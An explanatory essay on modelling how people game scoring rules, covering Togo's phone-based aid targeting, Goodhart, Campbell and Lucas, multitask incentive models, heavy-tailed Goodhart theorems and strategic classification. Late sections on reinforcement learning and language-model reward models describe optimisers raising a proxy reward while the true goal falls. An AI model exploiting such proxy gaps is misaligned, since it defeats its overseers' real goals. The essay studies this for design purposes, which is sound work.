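# How to model incentives, the gaming of algorithmic systems, and the goals those systems serve

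## What a model of gaming has to connect

Many institutions use a score to decide who gets something. Banks score borrowers, search engines rank web pages, and universities grade students. People who know or guess what raises the score often change what they do, and the score can then stop reflecting what the institution wanted to find out. A model of this process represents, in equations or a computer simulation, how people respond to a score and how their response affects the score's purpose.

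An emergency aid programme in Togo, West Africa, has all the parts that such a model needs. The government launched the programme, Novissi, in April 2020 to send cash to people who couldn't work because of pandemic lockdowns. Later that year, it and the charity GiveDirectly set out to extend the payments to the poorest people in the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative districts. The government had no register of who was poor, and the money would cover only 29% of the people there. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the method for choosing recipients. The researchers surveyed nearly 9,000 mobile subscribers about their living conditions, matched the answers to each subscriber's phone records, and trained an algorithm to predict from the records alone how poor a person was. The applicants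 predicted to be poorest received about $10 every two weeks.

The *goal* of a system is what its makers want it to achieve, whether or not anyone can observe it directly. Here, the goal is to get cash to the poorest people. The *measure* is the observed quantity that stands in for the goal, here predicted poverty. A *decision rule* is the formula or algorithm that turns observed features, such as calls per week or money spent on texts, into a score or a decision. The *reward* is what a person gains from a better score, and the *designer* is whoever chooses the rule, which in Togo meant the government and its partners. *Gaming* is action that raises the measure without a matching gain in the goal, as when an applicant with a decent income stops making calls for two months to look poor. *Improvement* is action that raises the measure by advancing the goal, as when a student learns the material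 before an exam.

A measure can miss its goal before anybody games it. Aiken and colleagues estimate that the phone-based rule missed 53% of the people whom their survey classed as poor, against 59–78% for the other methods open to the government. The survey's measure of poverty was also a proxy, based on a formula that accounts for roughly 48% of the variation in household consumption. The researchers also tried a much simpler rule, which picked the subscribers who spent least on calls and texts. It did worse, and they warn that it might invite gaming if an agency used it repeatedly. Repeated use is realistic, since GiveDirectly's *Five things we've learned using mobile data and AI/ML to identify people* (2025) describes further evaluations of phone-based selection in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Malawi and Bangladesh.

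### The loop, one step at a time

The numbers in this example of the simple spending rule are invented. One hundred people apply, 30 of them are poor, and the agency can pay 30. In data from before the programme, 18 of the 30 lowest spenders are poor, so the agency decides to pay the 30 lowest spenders and expects to reach 18 of the 30 poor applicants.

The reward now starts to change behaviour. Slee (2019), in *The Incompatible Incentives of Private Sector AI*, names three factors that determine whether a person responds: how hard it is to change the input, how much the output moves when the input does, and how much the output matters to the person. Under the spending rule, all three favour a response. Making fewer calls is a nuisance but not difficult, the result depends on a single number, and $20 a month is about ten days' consumption for somebody living on $1.90 a day, the poverty line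 that Aiken and colleagues use. Suppose ten better-off applicants cut their phone spending to almost nothing.

Their behaviour changes the measure, which determines who gets paid. The ten move to the bottom of the spending list and displace ten of the original thirty recipients. If the displaced ten have the same mix as the original thirty, six of them are poor. The agency still makes thirty payments, and the recipients now spend less on their phones than the first thirty did, so the group looks needier by the agency's measure. But the agency now reaches 12 poor people instead of 18.

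Eventually the designer *retrains* the rule, re-estimating it on data from a new survey. Before the programme, 60% of the low spenders were poor, against 17% of everyone else. Now the figures are 40% and 26%. Because phone spending has become a weak sign of poverty, the agency gives more weight to something else, perhaps the number of different people an applicant calls, and applicants can start changing that instead. Once nobody gains by hiding phone spending, it becomes informative again, and the next retraining may restore its weight. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, call the mixture of secrecy and periodic retraining the "industry approach". In their simulations, this back and forth could converge slowly or not at all. Their alternative, which they tried out on phone users in Kenya, builds the expected gaming into the rule from the start.

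How far real applicants go is an empirical question. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which a new census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey. They also cite a study from Colombia, where local officials learned the formula for programme eligibility and the manipulation that followed came to 7% of the national health and social security budget. The television figure may be a poor guide to the Togolese case, because misreporting a television is easier than giving up phone calls for months.

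Accuracy can fall without any gaming. When Aiken and colleagues used a model or phone records about 18 months out of date, precision (the share of chosen people who really are poor) dropped by 10–14%. People get richer or poorer over that time, and the phone habits that go with poverty change too. A modeller who attributed the whole drop to gaming would lead the designer to work on the wrong problem.

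### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Three writers described parts of this loop in the 1970s, and people who cite them now often run them together.

In the early 1970s many central banks began to set monetary targets. Each bank tended to pick whichever measure of the money supply had so far moved most steadily with national income, and tried to control inflation through it. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst in the measures that the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Goodhart (2018), in *Goodhart's law*, describes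 his own version as a humorous throwaway based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis. He adds that the authorities themselves, having set a target, may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others so that they can claim success, a possibility the slogan omits.

In his remark, Goodhart did not say who responds, what it costs them, or how much the regularity weakens. In the invented example, the link between phone spending and poverty weakened considerably but did not collapse. Nearly fifty years later, he returned to these questions in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which assumes that people can manipulate their data at a known cost and derives the resulting bias in predictions.

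Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, claimed that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more its use will distort the social process it should monitor. The claim about distorting the process goes beyond Goodhart. In one of Campbell's cases, a schooling experiment in Texarkana, private contractors earned money for pupils' gains on a test and taught them the answers to questions on it. The scores lost their meaning and the teaching got worse. Slee gives a more recent case, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, an algorithm that flags children at risk of abuse or neglect. Contact with social services can raise a family's risk score, so some families feel they have to withdraw from the services that support them.

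Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and his "the more, the more" wording gives the direction of the effect but not its size. A modeller has to specify how much corruption a given stake produces. The modeller also has to represent damage to the process separately from damage to the indicator, because a designer who repairs the indicator may leave the process as bad as before.

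The American economist Robert Lucas had a narrower complaint, which he published in 1976. Governments were using statistical models of the economy, fitted to past data, to predict what new policies would do. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that such a model consists of people's decision rules, and that the best decision for a person depends on the policy in force, so a change of policy changes the model. He wrote the economy as

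yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x stands for policy variables and other outside forces, ε is chance, and θ collects the numbers that describe how people behave. Standard practice treated θ as fixed. Lucas made it depend on λ, the policy rule.

One of Lucas's examples was inflation. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that output rises half a point above normal for every point of inflation that people did not expect. While everyone expects 2%, a year of 4% inflation comes with an extra point of output, and a statistician sees a dependable trade-off. If the government then holds inflation at 4% permanently, people come to expect 4% and the extra output disappears. Lucas granted that the models of his day forecast well in the short run, but he denied that this showed how a new policy would turn out. The same applies to scores. Accuracy on past applicants, who had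 no reason to shape their phone use, is weak evidence of accuracy once money depends on the score.

Lucas left the function θ(λ) for others to estimate case by case. For a scoring rule, that means finding out how hard it is to change each feature and how much people differ in their ability to do it. Lucas was not writing about scores, so he had no reason to separate a measure from the goal behind it, but a modeller must do so to tell gaming from improvement. One of his conclusions does bear on secrecy: outsiders can predict people's responses only when the policy is a rule that people know and understand. Björkegren and colleagues stress that the better people understand a rule, the more easily they manipulate it. Both can be true, because announcing a rule may make the response larger and also easier to forecast.

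### Whose goal counts

In ordinary speech, "gaming" is an accusation, and people disagree about who deserves it. Slee jokes that the verb is irregular: I follow the letter of the law, you teach to the test, they game the system.

In a well-known dispute over search rankings, the *New York Times* revealed in 2011 that links from a mass of irrelevant pages had helped the retailer JC Penney climb Google's results, and Google punished the company by pushing it down the rankings. Malte Ziewitz took up the case in an ethnographic study of British consultants who are paid to raise clients' positions in search results. According to the summary in Kozlowska's *Rethinking Gaming* (2021), these consultants work in a grey zone between the techniques Google approves and those it forbids, and Ziewitz calls the effort of finding their way there "ethical work". He regards it as a normal part of living with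 any system that ranks people, and thinks that talk of gaming wrongly sorts users into good and bad. Kozlowska asks two questions that more data on links would not answer: whether trading links is acceptable when paying for them is not, and whether a struggling small business deserves more leeway than JC Penney.

The evaluator's motives can be as doubtful as the applicant's. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) adds society as a third player beside the evaluator and the person under evaluation. It calls a person's full situation a *state* and classifies each state by four yes-or-no criteria: whether the person can reach it with the effort she has to spend, whether it passes the test, whether it has the property society wants to find, and whether it has the property the evaluator wants. In the paper's running example, a deliberately cartoonish law firm prefers recruits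 from affluent backgrounds and treats ease with golf as a sign of affluence. Some real law schools offer golf lessons to students who never learned. The table shows four of the paper's imaginary candidates, all of whom get the job.

| Successful candidate | Has what the firm wants | Has what society wants |
|---|---|---|
| Strong record, grew up playing golf | Yes | Yes |
| Strong record, learned golf at law school | No | Yes |
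| Weak record, grew up playing golf | Yes | No |
| Weak record, never played, lied about her experience | No | No |

Two of the four hires are right by either standard. Suppose the firm finds a way to spot people who took up golf late, and turns the second candidate away. Its accuracy rises from two in four to two in three by the firm's goal, but falls to one in three by society's. A modeller who had adopted the firm's goal without saying so would report this as a success against gaming.

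Laufer and colleagues think the golf lessons may well be ethically acceptable as a way of resisting an unjust barrier. They also show that evaluators can distort their own tests. In a study of 200 American colleges and universities, A grades made up 15% of all letter grades in 1960 and 43% in 2009. Higher grades please students and help universities, which want employable graduates and generous alumni, but they hurt those who rely on grades to tell students apart.

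Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that society has no single goal either, so adding a third player does not end the argument, but it does make the modeller write down a goal and say whose it is. Whether an act counts as gaming then follows from the definition, and the modeller does not have to judge the person's character. Slee reports that caseworkers in Ontario's welfare system sometimes enter false data so that the software will return the result their professional judgement supports. If the goal is a correct decision about need, and their judgement is sound, this is not gaming. Or imagine an applicant in Togo whose income collapsed last month but whose phone records still suggest she is well off, so she moves her calls to a second SIM card. She has corrected an error if the goal is to pay people who are poor today, but she has gamed the system if the goal is to pay people who were poor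 at the time of the survey.

### What a designer can ask

With the goal settled and the steps of the loop connected, a designer can compare choices on paper before trying them on people. Four come up in nearly every system:

- How strong should the reward be? A larger payment does more for each poor recipient, and it also makes looking poor worthwhile for more of the others.
- Which features should the rule use? Phone spending may predict poverty well in old data and still be a bad choice, because anyone can cut it. A weaker predictor that is hard to fake may reach more poor people once the payments begin.
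- Should the designer disclose the rule, where the law leaves a choice? GiveDirectly found phone-based selection hard to explain to recipients, and did better with a four-paragraph script, real-life scenarios and pictures. The charity wants people to understand the method so that they can give informed consent, but some of them could use the same understanding to change how they use their phones.
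- How often should the designer update the rule? An old rule decays even if nobody games it, as the 18-month-old model in Togo did. Frequent updates cost a new survey each time, and may do no more than chase the applicants' last move.

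## Writing down the goal, the measure and the reward

How strong a reward should be depends on what people can do to earn it. Economists who study pay model this with a person who divides her effort among several tasks and a measure that captures some of those tasks better than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gave the model its general form, and *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) used it to work out what makes one measure better than another. The short version below follows *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001). The model is about employees, but "pay" can mean anything that a better score brings.

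### The multitask model

A bank wants new business and pays its branch managers for every account they open. A manager can look for customers who want an account, or she can open accounts that nobody asked for, as some managers at the American bank Wells Fargo did. Write a₁ for her effort on real customers and a₂ for her effort on unwanted accounts. The model then has four lines:

goal = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, or f·a for short

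measure = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, or g·a

pay = s + b × measure

cost of effort = (a₁² + a₂²)/2, or |a|²/2

Each number in f is the amount that a unit of one kind of effort adds to the goal, and each number in g is the amount it adds to the measure. The salary is s, and b is the strength of the reward. The cost grows with the square of effort, so each further unit is harder than the last. Luck can affect both the goal and the measure, but a person who cares only about her average pay ignores it.

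The manager raises a₁ until the pay from one more unit, bg₁, equals the cost of that unit, a₁. She does the same for a₂. Her best response is therefore

a = bg

The goal, f, doesn't appear. What the bank wants affects her behaviour only through the measure it picks and the b it sets.

What the bank and the manager gain between them, the surplus, is the goal minus the cost of effort. Pay drops out because one side's expense is the other's income, and the bank can adjust the salary until she is willing to take the job. Putting in a = bg gives

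surplus = b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2

The benefit grows with b and the cost with b², so the surplus rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is at

b* = f·g/|g|²

and the surplus there is (f·g)²/(2|g|²), which equals |f|²cos²θ/2. Here θ is the angle between f and g, drawn as arrows on a chart with one axis for each kind of effort. If the bank could simply order the right effort, it would choose a = f and get |f|²/2. So cos²θ is the share of the possible surplus that the best reward of this type can secure. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Economists call a measure with a wide angle *distorted*.

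Suppose only real customers count towards the goal, f = (1, 0), while the measure counts every account alike, g = (1, 1). The angle θ between f and g is 45°, so cos²θ is one half. Holmström (2016) discusses this case in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*.

| Reward b | Each effort | Measure | Goal | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
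| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The best reward is b = 0.5, which yields a net value of 0.25 out of a possible 0.5. At b = 1 the bank pays the manager what a real account is worth to it, and she puts in the useful effort it would have ordered. That effort is worth 0.5 after its cost, but the effort she puts into opening accounts nobody wants costs 0.5, so the net value is zero. Holmström explains that b should be lower because useful effort is already at its ideal level near b = 1, so a slightly weaker reward loses almost none of its value and reduces wasted effort.

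b* can be small just because the measure uses large numbers, even if the measure is a good one. If the bank counted ten points per account, g would be (10, 10) and b* would drop to 0.05, but the surplus would still be 0.25. Gibbons calls this part of the formula scaling, as opposed to alignment. The angle alone doesn't determine how strong the reward should be either. If the measure leaves something out, with f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), the angle is again 45° and half of the possible surplus is again lost, but b* is 1. Nobody wastes effort on gaming, and in this version of the model a stronger reward for one task doesn't reduce effort on the other.

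People often judge a measure by how closely it has tracked the goal in past data, which can mislead for reasons Gibbons credits Baker with showing. A division's accounting earnings and the company's share price may move together because the business cycle, which the division's manager doesn't control, drives both. If she is paid on earnings, she can still neglect all the work that would bring benefits later. The angle between the measure and the goal depends on how her actions affect each of them. Lucas's warning about past data implies that the same holds for a scoring rule.

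Distortion is one of the two properties in Baker's account, and the other is risk. If pay depends on a noisy measure, a person who dislikes uncertainty wants compensation for it. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, separates the two losses:

surplus = (|f|²/2) × cos²θ × |g|²/(|g|² + rσ²)

where r is the person's dislike of risk and σ² the variance of the noise. With rσ² = 2 in the bank example, the last factor is one half, the surplus halves to 0.125, and the best b falls to 0.25. Employers seem to pay attention to both properties. In the contracts of car-dealership managers that *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) analyses, firms appear to base the main bonus on the best measure they have, judged by risk, distortion and openness to manipulation. They then appear to use other measures to restore the balance between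 tasks.

### What this version cannot show

In the table, the goal keeps rising because, with a = bg, it equals b(f·g), which is a straight line in b. If a stronger reward helps the goal at all, it therefore keeps helping without limit. Only the surplus turns down, because of the cost of effort. Counting that cost is reasonable for a bank, which has to pay managers enough to put up with the job. In a public scheme, the applicants bear the cost of gaming and nobody compensates them. A designer who leaves their cost out of this version of the model will always find that the strongest affordable reward is best, but that result comes from the assumption of straight lines rather than from any data.

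The goal can rise and then fall only if it is nonlinear in b. One possibility is that harm grows faster than the gaming itself. Suppose the goal is a₁ − a₂² and everything else is unchanged. Since both efforts equal b, the goal is b − b², which peaks at b = 0.5, returns to zero at b = 1 and is negative beyond that. If the designer also counts the cost of effort, the best b falls to 0.25. The Wells Fargo case is at least consistent with harm that grows this way. Holmström cites estimates that an unwanted account cost a customer about $2.50 and that all of them together earned the bank $2.6 million. Once the practice had spread and come to light, the bank paid $185 million in penalties, thousands of employees lost their jobs, and in his view the damage to the bank's reputation cost far more than the fines.

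A limit on time or attention has a similar effect, even if the goal is linear. Suppose a teacher has one unit of time. An hour of drilling for the test adds twice as much to the score as an hour of real teaching, but nothing to what the school wants, so f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 2). At first, a larger bonus increases both activities. At b = ⅓ she has used all her time, a third of it on teaching and two thirds on drilling. From then on, she can raise the score only by replacing teaching with drilling.

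| Reward b | Teaching | Drilling | Measure | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.83 | 0.17 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The measure rises throughout. If an hour of drilling raised the score only as much as an hour of teaching, she would have no reason to replace teaching with drilling, and the goal would level off instead of falling.

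When effort on one task makes another easier or harder, the angle between f and g is no longer a reliable guide to how much of the possible surplus the measure secures. Budde returns to f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1) but lets each effort make the other easier. The angle is still 45°, but the share rises from half to three quarters. If each effort instead makes the other harder to the same degree, the share is a third (assuming effort can't be negative). A modeller therefore needs to know how the tasks affect each other as well as what each adds to the measure.

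### When a weak reward, or none, is best

In all these examples, a person who gets no bonus does nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom instead assume that people like some amount of work, or at least don't mind it, and will do it for a fixed wage. A bonus can then eliminate work that the designer was getting without one.

Their example is a teacher who works on basic skills, which a test can measure, and on higher-order thinking, which it can't. Leaving risk aside, the best bonus for basic skills is

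b* = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more work on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more work on thinking. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the cost of effort, is the amount of work on thinking that each extra unit of work on basic skills displaces. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and the ratio is one half, the best bonus is 0.5. If B₂ is 2, the best bonus is zero, even though basic skills are worth having and the test may be perfectly accurate. If B₂ is 3, the best bonus is negative, so the school should reduce teachers' pay as scores rise. If the two kinds of work support each other, the ratio is negative and the bonus should exceed B₁.

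They also describe a case in which no bonus is worth paying. A homeowner wants her builder to finish on time, which she can check, and to take care, which no contract can specify. Suppose the builder is content to work ten hours a day for a fixed price and doesn't mind how he divides them. If the homeowner asks him to spend six hours on care and four on speed, he will agree. With any bonus for finishing early, an hour spent on speed pays him more than an hour spent on care, so he spends all ten on speed. If the house is worthless without care, the homeowner ends up with a worthless house. The proof doesn't require the builder to be averse to risk, which was the older explanation for weak incentives. But it does require the hours to be perfectly interchangeable to him and the unmeasured part of the job to be indispensable. If either condition is only roughly true, a small bonus may still be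 worthwhile.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite business patterns that fit their theory. Commercial building contracts often have clauses on timely completion, while home remodelling contracts rarely do. They attribute this to commercial buyers being able to specify and check quality, though they concede that homeowners also change their minds about the design, which would make such a clause useless. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants at the time. Managers of those restaurants typically got no explicit bonus, while franchisees, who owned the business and would bear any loss in its value, kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales. These patterns support the theory only loosely, because they don't come from tests in which somebody changed the reward and observed the neglected task.

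As a counterexample, Gibbons mentions a company that installs car windscreens, where output rose after it switched from salaries to pay per windscreen. He regards it as an exception, because few jobs are so narrow or so easy to monitor. I'd emphasise instead that whether such pay works depends on how much valuable work the measure misses, which is something for a modeller to find out before choosing b.

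A designer who can't measure the neglected work can protect it in other ways. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting jobs, so that one worker gets the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another gets the rest on a fixed wage. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) shows in a model that a firm can gain by hiring managers who care more than the firm does about whatever it measures badly. Because these managers already want to do the neglected task, the firm can safely reward the other one strongly. Most scoring systems have neither option, since a lender or an aid agency can't divide tasks among its applicants or choose them for what they care about. It can still lower the stakes or give the measure less weight.

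### A shortfall without any gaming

A measure gives disappointing results even when nobody responds to the reward, because the designer picks the highest scores. In the invented Togo example, 12 of the first 30 recipients weren't poor, before any applicant had changed anything.

Suppose that measure = goal + error, where goal and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The designer selects the top 1% by the measure. This group averages 3.77 on the measure but only 1.88 on the goal. People reach the top partly through merit and partly through lucky errors, and because the variances are equal, the two contribute equally on average. A designer who saw 3.77 at selection and 1.88 in a follow-up survey might suspect that half the score was fake, but the gap arises here without any gaming.

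Selecting a smaller top share widens the gap between the measure and the goal, but still raises the average on the goal. The top 10% average 2.48 on the measure and 1.24 on the goal, and the top 0.1% average 4.76 and 2.38. A modeller can calculate the expected shortfall in advance from survey data collected before the reward existed. Only a shortfall beyond that needs another explanation, such as gaming or outdated data.

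### How the tails of the error decide

The finding that harder selection keeps helping depends on the normal distribution. A pool of 10,000 applicants might have scores that are exactly right, except that a clerical error has added 100 points to ten of them at random. The top 1,000 applicants then average about 1.7 on the goal, and the top 100 about 2.4. But the top ten are the applicants with the wrong scores, and they average zero, the same as the whole population.

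The important property of the error is its *tail*, meaning how quickly errors become rare as they get larger. Under a normal distribution, each further point cuts their frequency by a larger proportion than the last. Under an exponential distribution, each further point cuts it by the same proportion. Under a power law, doubling the size of the error divides its frequency by a fixed number, so very large errors keep turning up. Statisticians call this kind of tail *heavy*.

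As the designer raises the cut-off, every candidate needs a larger error to pass, but a poor candidate always needs a slightly larger one than a good candidate. With normal errors, this difference matters more as the cut-off rises, so good candidates make up a growing share of those who pass. With exponential errors, a good candidate remains more likely to pass by the same factor, so the mix of those who pass settles down. With power-law errors, the difference eventually hardly matters because both candidates need a very large error, and selection becomes almost random.

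Mathematicians have turned this reasoning into theorems, the most exact versions of Goodhart's law so far. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) mostly assume that the error and the goal are independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption.

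| Goal | Error | Average goal as the cut-off rises | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | Keeps rising | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| No upper limit | Tail lighter than exponential, independent | Rises without limit | Kwa and colleagues |
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then stays level | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the population average | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
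| Tail sufficiently lighter than the error's | Heavy, independent | Ends at the population average | Kwa and colleagues |
| Normal | Normal, correlated with the goal, smaller variance | Rises without limit | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Exponential | Heavy, largest where the goal is low | Falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Limited above, unlimited below | Tail heaviest where the goal is worst | Falls without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

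Papers define "weak" and "strong" Goodhart's law differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law "weak" when pushing the measure further has no effect on the goal and "strong" when it harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call it "strong" when the goal falls to its minimum and "weak" when the goal stays stuck below its maximum. They add "benign" for cases where the measure loses its correlation with the goal among the top scorers but the goal still rises. An even spread with power-law errors is therefore strong in the 2024 paper and weak in the 2025 one.

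If the measure's error is independent of the goal, a better candidate is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one, so the people selected can't be worse on average than the population. Overly strict selection can lose the gains that milder selection would have made, but it can do worse than random selection only if the errors favour bad candidates. Gaming can produce such errors, for instance if the people furthest from the goal have the most to gain from faking.

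This can happen even with normal distributions. By Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula, the average goal changes by (A + C)/(A + B + 2C) for each point added to a high cut-off, where A is the variance of the goal, B is the variance of the error, and C is their covariance, which is negative when large errors go with low goals. With A = 1, B = 4 and C = −1.5, each extra point lowers the average goal by a quarter of a point. But the measure is then negatively correlated with the goal across the whole population, which a designer with decent data would notice. The heavy-tailed cases are harder to detect because the harm may appear only among the very top scorers. The two examples of severe harm at the bottom of the table were specially constructed, so they show that such harm is possible but not how common it is.

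Even a measure that correlates highly with the goal can be unsafe for picking only the top few candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, in which a measure that correlates 0.9 with the goal is safe only for picking roughly the top half, and picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. In the example above with normal distributions, the correlation was just 0.71, and the top 1% still beat the top 10% comfortably. They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users grow attached to whatever it shows them, and a test that underestimates this attachment. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the test and the goal correlated at 0.8, but the algorithm that did best on the test scored 986 on the goal, when the best available score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard this toy example as only suggestive.

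There is little evidence yet on whether the errors in real measures are light-tailed or heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, programs that score a language model's output in place of a human judge. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too, but the researchers doubt that the errors are independent of quality. For a scoring rule that selects people, the useful data are the true outcomes of the very highest scorers, because an accuracy figure for the whole population contains almost no information about them.

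### Simulated learners

Before these theorems, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) looked for the rise and fall in computer experiments. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The researchers built many small artificial worlds, such as grids to move through, and gave each a true reward and a series of imperfect substitutes. They then trained programs on the substitutes with increasing intensity. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. That share depends on the worlds and rewards they chose to generate, so it isn't an estimate of how often this happens in systems in use.

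Their explanation is similar to the example of the teacher with limited time. Both rewards are linear functions of how often the program visits each state of its world, and more visits to one state mean fewer to another. Training first moves the program directly towards higher substitute reward, which also increases the true reward if the angle between the two directions is under 90°. Once the program reaches a limit on what is possible, it can only move along that limit, which may reduce the true reward. A smaller angle makes this less likely.

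If the designer knows the maximum possible size of the angle, she can also use it to decide when to stop training, before performance on any goal within that angle could start to fall. Stopping early prevented the fall in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the kind of world. If the real angle is larger than the maximum she assumed, the protection can fail completely.

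Kwa and colleagues then examined a common safeguard in language model development, a penalty for straying from the starting model. They proved that when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, the penalty does not guarantee any improvement on the goal. A model can stray arbitrarily little and score arbitrarily high while doing no better on the goal than the starting model. This is possible because, unless the score is capped, a very rare output with a gigantic error is enough to raise the average score.

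## Choosing how people respond to a scoring rule

The branch manager in the multitask model earns a little more for every extra account, and anybody in her place would respond as she does. Many scoring rules work differently. A lender, for example, either approves or refuses an application, so one more point matters a great deal to an applicant just below the line and not at all to most others. Some applicants can also gain that point far more easily than the rest. Modelling such a rule requires deciding who moves first, how much money or effort it takes to change a feature, and how well people judge whether the change is worth it.

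### The designer moves first

Computer scientists call this problem *strategic classification*. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) studies it in spam filtering. An email provider picks a filter, and senders then rewrite their messages to get past it. Economists call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower sees it and chooses the response that is best for itself. The provider, as leader, can predict the messages that each possible filter would provoke and pick the filter that does best against them.

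Brückner and Scheffer compare the designer-first order with two alternatives. In the first, senders want to hurt the provider as much as possible, but a real fraudster wants to make money, and his gain isn't exactly the provider's loss. In the second, both sides choose at the same time, which stops making sense once senders can test messages against the filter. The designer-first order therefore suits rules that people can see or probe, though it is pessimistic for rules that they can't.

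*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models ordinary applicants rather than spammers. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, so a school might want to use it in admissions, but parents who learn this can buy books that nobody reads. In the model, each person starts with true features x, sees the published rule, and can change her features to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). If the rule would reject her, she makes the lowest-cost change that would get her accepted, but only if acceptance is worth more to her than the cost. The designer wants to make as many correct decisions as possible, judged by people's original features. The model therefore treats every change as gaming, even when parents buy books and the child reads them.

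The models also generally assume that the designer knows what people gain from a better decision and what they give up to make each change, as Podimata (2025) explains in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of the field. The only thing the designer is assumed not to know is people's original features. In practice, somebody first has to measure what people give up to make each change.

### What a change costs

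A person's *manipulation cost* is the cost to her of changing a feature by a given amount. The formula for this cost determines which features people change and by how much.

The cost of changing features can be modeled as a distance, with a fixed cost per unit of each feature, added across features. It can also be quadratic, growing with the square of the change. Brückner and Scheffer used a quadratic cost for spam, and the cost of effort in the multitask model was also quadratic. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) gives formulas for the best response to a pass mark under each type of cost. Suppose an applicant is 6 points short, and the first of two features costs twice as much to change as the second.

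| Weights on the two features | Changes with fixed prices | Changes with quadratic costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 and 15 | 5.3 and 7.1 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 8.6 and 0 | 6.3 and 5.4 |

With linear costs, an applicant changes only the feature that raises her score most for a given cost, and a small change in the weights can make her switch to the other feature. With quadratic costs, she changes both features and adjusts gradually as the weights change. The sudden swings in behaviour that a linear model predicts may therefore come from the cost formula rather than from the applicants. Under quadratic costs, the first small change costs almost nothing, so the model predicts that everyone games a little if each extra point brings some reward. This prediction is doubtful when even a small change requires lying.

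Some changes are impossible in the time available. A loan applicant can open or close a card this month, but she can't acquire ten years of credit history. A graph can represent this. Each point is a possible set of features, and a line joins two points if a person can get from one to the other. A person changes her features if the rule rejects her current ones and accepts a set she can reach. A modeller can turn any cost function into such a graph by joining two points whenever moving from one to the other costs less than acceptance is worth, but the graph doesn't record how much each move costs.

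Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, think a graph is a natural way to model people's responses when experts can list the possible moves. They also study a designer who knows the graph but has to learn the right rule from one applicant at a time. In the worst case, over a long enough run, the number of mistakes she makes grows at least in proportion to the largest number of moves open to any one person, even if a perfect rule exists. This suggests choosing features that people can change in only a few ways.

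Hardt and colleagues preferred *separable* costs, where each state has its own cost, regardless of how a person reached it. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra books. For separable costs, they found a fast method that gets arbitrarily close to the best rule. For costs in general, including some ordinary distances, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. Nobody knows a fast method that always works for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

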